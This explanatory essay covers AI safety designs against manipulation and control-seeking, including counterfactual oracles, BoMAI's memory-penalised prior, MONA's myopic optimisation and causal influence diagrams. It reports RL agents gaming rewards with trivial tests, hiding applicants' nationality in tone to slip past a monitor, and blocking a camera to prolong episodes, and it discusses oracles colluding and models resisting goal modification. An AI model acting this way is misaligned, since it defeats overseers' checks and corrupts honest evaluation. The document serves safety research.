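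Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, solve this with chance. After the oracle writes its answer, a random device occasionally triggers an "erasure", in which no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the episode ends, and only then do people read the answer. If $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the oracle's answer, the reward can be

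$$R = -I_E\,(F - o)^2$$

The oracle maximizes its expected reward by answering with $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, its best estimate of $F$ given the event $E$ that nobody reads the answer. When people do read the answer, the reward is fixed at zero, so the oracle gains nothing by escaping or misleading them. The reward depends on the outcome only when nobody reads the answer, so the answer cannot affect that outcome through a reader. The outcome can therefore be measured a year later without giving the oracle a reason to influence events during that year.

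The main experiment used 26 fictional companies, whose profits were 25, 24 and so on down to 0 when nobody saw the forecast. When people did see it, a company's profit was 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. The oracle, a small neural network, learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody saw the forecast, but its error never went to zero when people did.

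Safety requires accepting that remaining error. An oracle that people always read could score better, but it would earn its reward by moving the same company's profit. If it forecast 10.5, the profit would be 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, and the forecast would look perfect.

For warnings, people need a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted outcome. The original design has to erase some answers before anyone reads them, and the oracle learns only from those, so if designers erase one answer in 50, it gets feedback on 2 percent of its answers. The paper proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

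Armstrong and O'Rourke require the question to be precise enough for a machine to score. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. They also require the scoring machine to resist manipulation, because it still receives the answer.

People also should not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. The first oracle might expect them to read the second one's answer, and its prediction would then describe a world influenced by an oracle. This condition could be hard to meet. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* observes that building one oracle is evidence that others can exist. Nobody can guarantee that a rival company's oracle will have an erasure on the same day.

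A related condition applies to oracles that people do read and that are limited to a short list of safe answers. Suppose that 5-bit messages are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs a 10-bit answer. The designers might ask two oracles for half of the answer each. If they reward the first oracle before asking the second, the two stay separate. But if they must see both halves before scoring either, a causal path runs from the first oracle's answer through the second's to the first oracle's reward, and the two could combine harmless halves into a dangerous message.

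### Scoring the operator's predictions

If an agent is rewarded for the accuracy of the operator's predictions, its reward also depends on outcomes outside the room. Cohen's earliest idea for BoMAI used this kind of reward, as he explained in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The operator would read the agent's answer and then receive a randomly chosen prediction task, such as whether a certain change to hemoglobin would suppress another molecule's activity.

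In the real world, a causal path runs from the agent's answer through the operator to those events, since the operator may return to the laboratory and act on the advice. Cohen would remove this path only from the agent's world-model, through the restriction that keeps the agent from expecting to rig the results.

This cut is less secure than an erasure. When Armstrong and O'Rourke's machine hides an answer, the path through the reader is physically absent. In Cohen's version the path exists but the agent cannot take it into account, so safety depends on how well the designers control what the agent can believe. The operator's mind also remains a mediator. The agent gains nothing from flattery, because the operator no longer hands out the reward, but it would get as much reward from a hypnotized operator who predicted well as from one who understood the subject.

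Cohen noticed that a badly chosen score would produce useless advice. Because most treatments fail, an agent under a simple scoring rule could tell the operator to answer "it won't work" to every question, however plausible the treatment sounded. If the tasks were unrelated to the operator's question, a researcher who asked about cancer might be taught economics, because that was where their knowledge had the most gaps. Cohen suggested choosing tasks related to the question, though he did not express much confidence in the whole approach.

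### Approval in place of outcomes

*MONA* shrinks the episode to a single action. Its name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$ the agent maximizes only

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

where $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may be a person, a trained model or even a research project, but must not base the estimate on what the action actually led to.

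In a causal influence diagram, this removes every arrow from later states and rewards to the agent's objective. *MONA* proves that the agent then has control incentives over only the current state, reward and approval, whereas an ordinary agent also has them over later ones. The MONA agent still has an incentive to convince the overseer, since an action that only looks promising earns as much approval as one that is promising.

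A footnote by Carlsmith helps explain why such an agent can still be useful. Suppose an action at time 1 produces gold coins at time 5. Training can reward the agent at time 6 for the coins it got, or at time 3 for the coins a supervisor predicted at time 2. If the prediction were perfect, both methods would change the agent in exactly the same way. Carlsmith does not extend the incentivized episode to cover predicted consequences, but he warns that short episodes with good predictions could still train an agent to pursue distant goals. The coins are a mediator between the action and the reward only under the first method, since the second uses the supervisor's prediction instead.

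The experiments compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem, and another for code that passed. The ordinary agent learned to write very simple tests, such as a set that all had the same correct output, and code that passed them without solving the problem. *MONA*'s agent earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests, and this result held across ten runs. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, and they believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

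In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision 70 percent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a low debt-to-income ratio. When the nationality on the same application was changed to English, it wrote of an extremely low margin that needed careful consideration. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing. The agent trained with *MONA*'s method scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and swapping the nationality label made little difference to its decisions.

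The monitor seems to have mattered less than one would expect. In one run, the ordinary agent still hid nationality in the tone even though the researchers had accidentally rewarded mentioning it. They suspect the model tended to avoid the subject before training.

In the last experiment, the agent could affect when the episode ended. Its task was to push a block into a hole on a small grid, and the episode ended when a camera detected a block going in. Each block gave a reward of 1, and each step reduced the reward by 0.01. An agent that planned far enough ahead put one block in front of the camera so that the episode would continue after the first success, then pushed in both. Pushing in the second block increases the total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. An agent that optimized one step at a time, guided by approval based on the intended behavior, never learned to block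 the camera. When the approval was less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, but even with very noisy approval, it did the task well at some planning horizons without blocking the camera.

The path from outcomes to approval can easily return. In one variation, each loan summary went to a frozen copy of the decision-maker instead of an overseer, and the copy's result served as the approval. The agent soon learned to encode nationality in a way that the frozen copy picked up. Approval depended on an outcome again, so the agent had a reason to control that outcome. A slow overseer could cause the same problem by accident. If a panel takes a month to approve a household robot's plan and the robot has already carried it out, the panel can see the results before it decides.

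*MONA* also has drawbacks. An overseer would probably not have approved the Go program AlphaGo's move 37, which at first looked like a blunder to top players. The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that contains the expected answers to its tests. Designers should therefore make each step no larger than they can evaluate. According to the January 2025 paper, the systems of the time probably did not need the method.

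### Missing arrows and harm without a motive

The path test is only as reliable as the diagram, and two engineers can draw the same room differently. If one draws a single node for "the reward" and the other draws separate nodes for the number entered and the number stored, the room may pass the test on the first diagram and fail it on the second. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables. They also describe the choice of which variables to protect as a complicated ethical decision.

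Designers can partly compensate by drawing every arrow they are unsure about. Adding an arrow can create a path but never remove one, so if the outside world has no path to the reward in this diagram, it has none whichever of the doubtful arrows are real. This doesn't help with variables that nobody thought of, and the sealed room's list of channels has the same weakness.

The estimates used in path-specific objectives could also be wrong. Beyond a single step, no experiment can measure how much of an effect travels along each path, so designers need a simulator or additional assumptions. But Farquhar and colleagues show that the control incentive disappears even if the estimate of the protected variables is inaccurate, as long as the estimate does not depend on the agent's action. In the tampering example, suppose the designers wrongly think the outside world would have added 0.5 by default.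 Honest work then scores 1.2 and tampering 0.7, so the agent still works honestly.

An unlisted path does more damage than a wrong estimate. If 0.6 of the 0.8 from tampering comes through a courier whom the designers left off the list of protected variables, tampering scores 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which is more than honest work scores. In this example, protection fails once more than 0.5 comes through unlisted paths.

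Even a perfect diagram would not solve the third problem, which is that an agent with no reason to control a variable may still harm it. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if unmotivated actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare this to protecting a user's files. Making the user type "Delete my repo" prevents accidental deletion but does not stop an intruder, while a secret password helps against both. Removing a control incentive prevents only deliberate harm, so it is enough only where accidental harm is already unlikely. The article recommender failed this condition because any accurate system changed its users. In a worse case, the articles that interest users most might also radicalize them.

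Farquhar and colleagues reply that some important variables are probably stable. A stray action is unlikely to rewrite an isolated reward program, and political beliefs already withstand pressure from many directions. Later evidence on persuasion gives the second example mixed support, since open conversation changed people's views far more than covert argument did. Farquhar and colleagues concede that designers can only test for stability, which is a matter of degree, though one example is enough to prove a variable unstable.

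Adding a penalty for damaging the protected variable would restore the control incentive, because the reward would then depend on that variable, and the variable would again lie on a path from action to reward. For each variable, the designer has to choose between an agent that is indifferent to it and an agent with a reason to manage it.

Causal influence diagrams also describe what would be optimal for an agent, which may differ from what a trained system does. *MONA* says that its method removes the incentive for multi-step cheating but does not guarantee that the agent won't cheat. An agent could have learned to cheat this way in earlier training, or it could act on a world model that includes a causal link its designers left out of their diagram.

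## Whether the agent's learned model contains the boundary

A causal diagram of the sealed room describes the real setup, but the agent chooses its actions using its world-model. It is unambitious only if, according to that model, power outside the room is useless. BoMAI does not start with true beliefs. It has to learn how the world behaves from the text and numbers it receives while the door is closed, and it never observes the outside directly.

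Accurate predictions do not guarantee that the agent's learned model contains the boundary, because the stored-reward hypothesis fits an untampered record as well as the intended hypothesis does. Cohen and colleagues therefore rely on a prior that favors world-models containing the boundary.

### Little memory during an episode, unlimited memory afterwards

Each of BoMAI's world-models is a program for a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes divided into cells. One tape lists the agent's actions, another supplies random bits, and the program writes its predicted observations and rewards on a third. The program also has two tapes for working memory, a short one with $\ell$ cells and an endless one.

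The program alternates between two phases. In the episode phase, it reads actions and writes predictions but cannot move along the endless tape, so it has to use the short one for its computation. After every $m$ actions, it enters the inter-episode phase, in which it can use the endless tape but cannot write predictions.

Suppose the operator goes home after an episode, sleeps badly and gives lower rewards the next day. An accurate program has to account for the bad night, but it can do so between episodes, when memory is unlimited. During the episode it only needs to track the state of the room, which has a finite number of configurations. Such a program models the outside world as frozen until the door opens, and Cohen and colleagues write that an agent sees no incentive to intervene in a world it believes is frozen.

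A program that represents the stored-reward hypothesis cannot postpone this work, because it has to write down the reward for step 12 before it reads the next action. Under this hypothesis, that reward depends on what people will do after the door opens. The program therefore has to simulate on the short tape everything that happens in the room, as well as the operator's journey home, the conversation with an accomplice and the tampering.

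The prior makes that memory expensive. In the simpler version of the design, a world-model's prior weight is proportional to

$$\beta^{\ell}, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

If one of two otherwise alike programs needs 20 more cells, its weight at $\beta = 0.5$ is $0.5^{20}$, or about one millionth, of the other's. At $\beta = 0.1$, it is $10^{-20}$ of the other's.

The 2021 version also counts a program's internal states, because a program could otherwise avoid the penalty by storing information there instead of on the tape. Doubling the number of states $S$ adds as much storage as one extra cell, so the exponent becomes $\ell + \log_2 S$. A program with 1,024 states is therefore penalized as if it used ten extra cells.

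The prior's penalty on the larger program is fixed, while evidence accumulates with each episode. If the larger program gives each new episode's data twice the probability that the smaller one does, it overcomes a millionfold penalty in about 20 episodes. If the two predict equally well, the smaller program keeps its full advantage. The prior therefore does not stop the agent from eventually learning an accurate model, but it does decide between models that no amount of data can distinguish.

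### Benign world-models and the memory they need

A program's output is a string of bits, and nothing that happens outside the room can cause it. Cohen and colleagues therefore needed to define what it means for a program's rewards to "depend on" the outside world. They say a world-model models a real-world feature if, for every possible sequence of actions, its predicted rewards have the same probability distribution that the feature would have in reality. Maximizing reward in such a world-model amounts to maximizing the feature in the world.

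A world-model is benign if it models a feature whose value in episode $i$ is not affected by outside events that the agent's actions in episode $i$ caused. The number the operator enters is such a feature. A bad night may lower it, but the agent's actions in that episode did not cause the bad night. The number stored in memory that someone reads a week later does not qualify, because the agent's words may have led someone to change it. A world-model that matches no recognizable feature is also not benign. An agent that plans with a benign world-model is unambitious.

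The safety result depends on an unproved premise, the Space Requirements Assumption. Let $\mu$ be a perfectly accurate world-model. A world-model is $\varepsilon$-accurate if, for the actions the agent actually takes, its probability for any future event differs from the true one by at most $\varepsilon$. The assumption is that, for small enough $\varepsilon$, every $\varepsilon$-accurate world-model that is not benign uses more memory than $\mu$. The intuition is that simulating the room and the outside world takes more memory than simulating the room alone.

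### What the theorem guarantees

Given this assumption, Cohen and colleagues prove the Eventual Benignity theorem. If $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is the most probable world-model at the start of episode $i$, which is the one BoMAI plans with, then

$$\lim_{\beta \to 0} P\left[\text{there is an } i_0 \text{ such that } \hat\nu^{(i)} \text{ is benign for all } i > i_0\right] = 1$$

The proof combines three statements:

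1. With probability 1, the leading world-model eventually becomes $\varepsilon$-accurate and stays that way. Hutter had proved this in earlier work.
2. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the leading world-model eventually stops using more memory than $\mu$ approaches 1.
3. By assumption, an $\varepsilon$-accurate world-model that is not benign uses more memory than $\mu$.

Suppose the first two statements now hold and a non-benign world-model becomes the leading one. That model is $\varepsilon$-accurate, so it must use more memory than $\mu$, which contradicts the second statement.

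To prove the second statement, Cohen and colleagues treat all programs larger than $\mu$ as a single combined model. The probability that this model repeatedly assigns the data at least $c$ times the probability that the true model does is at most $1/c$. A small $\beta$ gives the combined model so little initial weight that it could outweigh the true model only if $c$ were very large.

The theorem does not give $i_0$ or a safe value of $\beta$, and a rough calculation suggests both could be extreme. Suppose a program's prior weight is $v\beta^\ell$, where $v$ is its share before the memory penalty. All programs larger than $\mu$ then together weigh $\beta/((1-\beta)v)$ times as much as $\mu$, and the probability that they keep regaining the lead is at most this ratio. If $v$ for the true program is one in a trillion, keeping the ratio to 0.1 percent requires a $\beta$ of about $10^{-15}$.

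Such a severe penalty slows learning. If an accurate model of the room needs a million more cells than a crude one, and each episode's data favor it by a factor of ten, it overtakes the crude one only after 15 million episodes, or more than 3,000 years at two hours each. Until then the agent plans with cruder models, but the Space Requirements Assumption covers only highly accurate ones.

Wei Dai saw a similar difficulty with $\beta$, the parameter that penalized computing time in an earlier version. Designers would need a value that made the agent both safe and useful, but they could not safely find it by trial and error. In the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen answered that designers could start with a value so low that the agent is useless and then raise it. Dai replied that designers who didn't know how wide the safe range was could overshoot it.

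### Evidence from ten small environments

To test their assumption, Cohen and colleagues checked whether agents need more memory in larger environments. In September 2019 they looked at the public leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. From the neural-network agents that scored above the median in each environment, they selected the one that used the least memory. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer and the environment's size by the number of variables in its state. They excluded environments in which the agent sees raw pixels, because their measure of size doesn't work there.

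| Environment | State variables | Network width |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 20 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 8 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 24 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 64 |
| Lunar lander, two versions | 8 | 64 and 128 |
| Walker and ant | 11 | 64 and 110 |
| Bipedal walker, standard and hardcore | 24 | 400 and 1,600 |

Width generally grows with the number of variables. Cohen and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and present it mainly to show that researchers can test the assumption. Comparing an environment with a larger one that contains it, as the world contains the room, would be more relevant, but they found no such data.

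The table has other weaknesses. These networks choose actions, whereas the assumption is about programs that predict observations and rewards. The two bipedal walkers have the same number of state variables, but one walker's network is four times as wide as the other's, so width probably reflects a task's difficulty as well as its size. A room with a person in it is also far more complex than anything with 24 variables.

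### Whether simulating the outside world could pay for itself

A reader named Joe and the researcher David Krueger raised a more specific doubt in the forum discussion. They were criticizing an assumption about computing time that Cohen has since dropped, but their point also applies to memory. To predict rewards, a world-model has to predict the operator, who spends part of the episode thinking about what will happen afterwards. The model might predict those thoughts by simulating the later events. It would then already have the simulation it needs to make rewards depend on the outside world.

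Cohen answered that a program could simulate the operator's thoughts about the future without simulating the future itself. Operators do not imagine every outside event that matters for later episodes, so a program that simulated all of these events during the episode would do some unnecessary work. He accepted that part of the work might be useful. Krueger was more concerned about approximate models, for which a rough simulation of the world might take less computation than a detailed simulation of a person imagining it.

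The present assumption has the same weakness, because it compares a perfect model with rivals that may be slightly imperfect. Suppose a program saves 1,000 cells by ignoring rare details of the room and uses 600 of them for a rough simulation of the outside. It would need less memory than $\mu$ but would not be benign. The strict definition of accuracy helps because it covers the entire future, so an error that recurred in every episode would soon exceed $\varepsilon$. But nobody has proved that such savings disappear when $\varepsilon$ is small.

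### Christiano's criticisms and the period before the limit

Paul Christiano's two most technical criticisms concern the earlier prior, which Cohen had replaced by February 2020. That prior penalized the time taken to run a world-model but not the time taken to write it down. Christiano noticed that a world-model could avoid nearly all of the penalty by storing a table of precomputed predictions for the first $N$ episodes. By his estimate, the penalty would have no effect until $N$ exceeded the longest running time of any program of about a trillion bits that eventually stops, a number beyond any physical scale. Cohen agreed and awarded him $90.

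Wei Dai also made the other criticism, which involved simulated aliens. A short program might simulate a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve and learn to predict BoMAI's operator. The beings could predict accurately until their program became the leading world-model, and then use it to manipulate the agent. Cohen thought there was perhaps a one in five chance that such programs would dominate at some point, which he considered very high. The new prior gives low weight to programs that run a civilization during an episode. However, it doesn't penalize tape used between episodes, so the beings could think then and leave a compact set of predictions on the short tape.

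Christiano's broader point, that a result about the limit allows finitely many failures along the way, still applies to the current version.

Cohen considered having the human mentor choose all the actions in the first $E$ episodes, so that the agent would take control only once its world-model was benign. This does not fully work, because the agent's predictions about its own behavior become accurate only after it starts acting, and a larger $E$ postpones that too. He could not think of a plausible world-model that would be dangerous after the agent took control but before those predictions became accurate. But he gave this little weight, because it had taken him months to notice the stored-reward problem.

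The 2021 paper gives an informal argument about the same period. The agent will soon learn that it gets no more reward in an episode once the door opens, and the mentor can easily teach it this through repetition. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to form elaborate plans there. It seems plausible that the agent would learn in that order, but this lesson is only about future rewards. An agent could learn it thoroughly and still suspect that someone might later rewrite the rewards already recorded.

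### Goals without a deadline

BoMAI's designers write its goal into the algorithm, and the agent learns only its world-model. Engineers train neural networks differently, by making many small changes to a network's parameters that increase its reward. They do not assign prior weights to a list of hypotheses, so they have no such weights to which they could apply a memory penalty. If the network comes to pursue a goal, it also learns that goal through training.

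Carlsmith gives the example of training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn a goal of collecting coins within the ten minutes or over all time. If both versions collect 40 coins in every training run, they receive the same reward, so training does not directly favor either one. This differs from a cross-episode incentive because no reward after the ten minutes influences training. Carlsmith compares the model with the longer-term goal to people who care about the distant future, although evolution could not have selected them for what happens in a trillion years.

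Goals may well lack deadlines by default. *Non-myopia stories*, a forum post, argues that "maximize stamps indefinitely" is simpler than a goal that stops at 11:59 pm today. If training favors simple goals, it may therefore favor goals without a deadline. In BoMAI, however, a preference for programs that use less memory favors the boundary, because a program that leaves out the outside world needs less memory.

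Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt that such goals will develop. Training penalizes a long-term goal whenever it reduces reward within the episode. Suppose a model has five minutes to solve a math problem and instead writes a message asking people around the world to solve it sometime in the next century. It gets a low score, and training changes it. A model can also respect the boundary without having any concept of an episode, for example if its only goal is to give an honest answer, regardless of what the answer leads to.

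A network may also measure time differently from its designers. During training, the relevant unit may be simulator steps, words in a conversation or clicks. It is unclear how a limit of 100 clicks would apply in an office where a user may wait a week between replies. Carlsmith thinks this makes goals that extend past the episode more likely, because a goal confined to the episode has to stop at a particular point in calendar time.

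Engineers can try to remove goals that extend past the deadline by offering the model a trade, such as giving up 5 coins now for 50 after the deadline, and training it not to accept. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this method as long as the model does not know that it is in training. A model that knows may decline the trade because accepting would lead the engineers to change its goal, and the engineers would then learn nothing from the test.

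He describes another way gradient descent could lengthen a short-term goal, which is that a model with long-term aims would try harder to score well in training. He is unsure whether this could happen, since each small change would have to increase the reward. For comparison, he doubts that any tiny change to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with family would make that person devoted to the distant future.

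### The time horizons of existing models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models weigh the future, mostly by asking them to choose between sums of money. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fit a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward $n$ months away is worth $1/(1+kn)$ times as much as the same reward now, for some constant $k$. Across models, this curve fit better as scale increased, while exponential discounting fit worse. The difference matters most at long delays. If both curves fall to one half after 12 months, the hyperbolic value after 60 months is about 17 percent and the exponential value is about 3 percent.

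Other results are mixed. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested kept applying high discount rates even when told to take a long view, although DeepSeek-reasoner shifted toward delayed rewards. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi et al., 2026) finds that models discount the future several times less steeply than people, but that this preference is unstable across contexts. That instability may explain some of the disagreement.

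None of these studies tests an episode boundary, and a model's answers about money may not predict what it would do to gain reward. But neither curve reaches zero, so the studies give no evidence that ordinary training alone produces an episode's sharp cut-off.

Engineers may be able to look for a time horizon inside the network. Rios-Sialer and colleagues traced temporal preference to the middle and upper layers of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and found that activity there encodes the time horizon. They also found suggestive evidence that they could shift the preference by adding a vector to that activity. If this works reliably in larger models, engineers could check a model's time horizon without relying on its behavior.

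Behavior alone may be a poor guide to whether a model's goals end with the episode. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model may want approval for its own sake, or to avoid modification or gain influence later. The first kind could be myopic, but the second has a goal beyond the episode. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes another kind of model, which cares only about the return on a single action, a shorter horizon than the designers intended. It notes that these models typically behave like models that care about the whole episode. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists whether reward-seeking makes a model harder to align as an unanswered question, and finds the case for concern strongest for models that please their overseers now to accomplish something else later.
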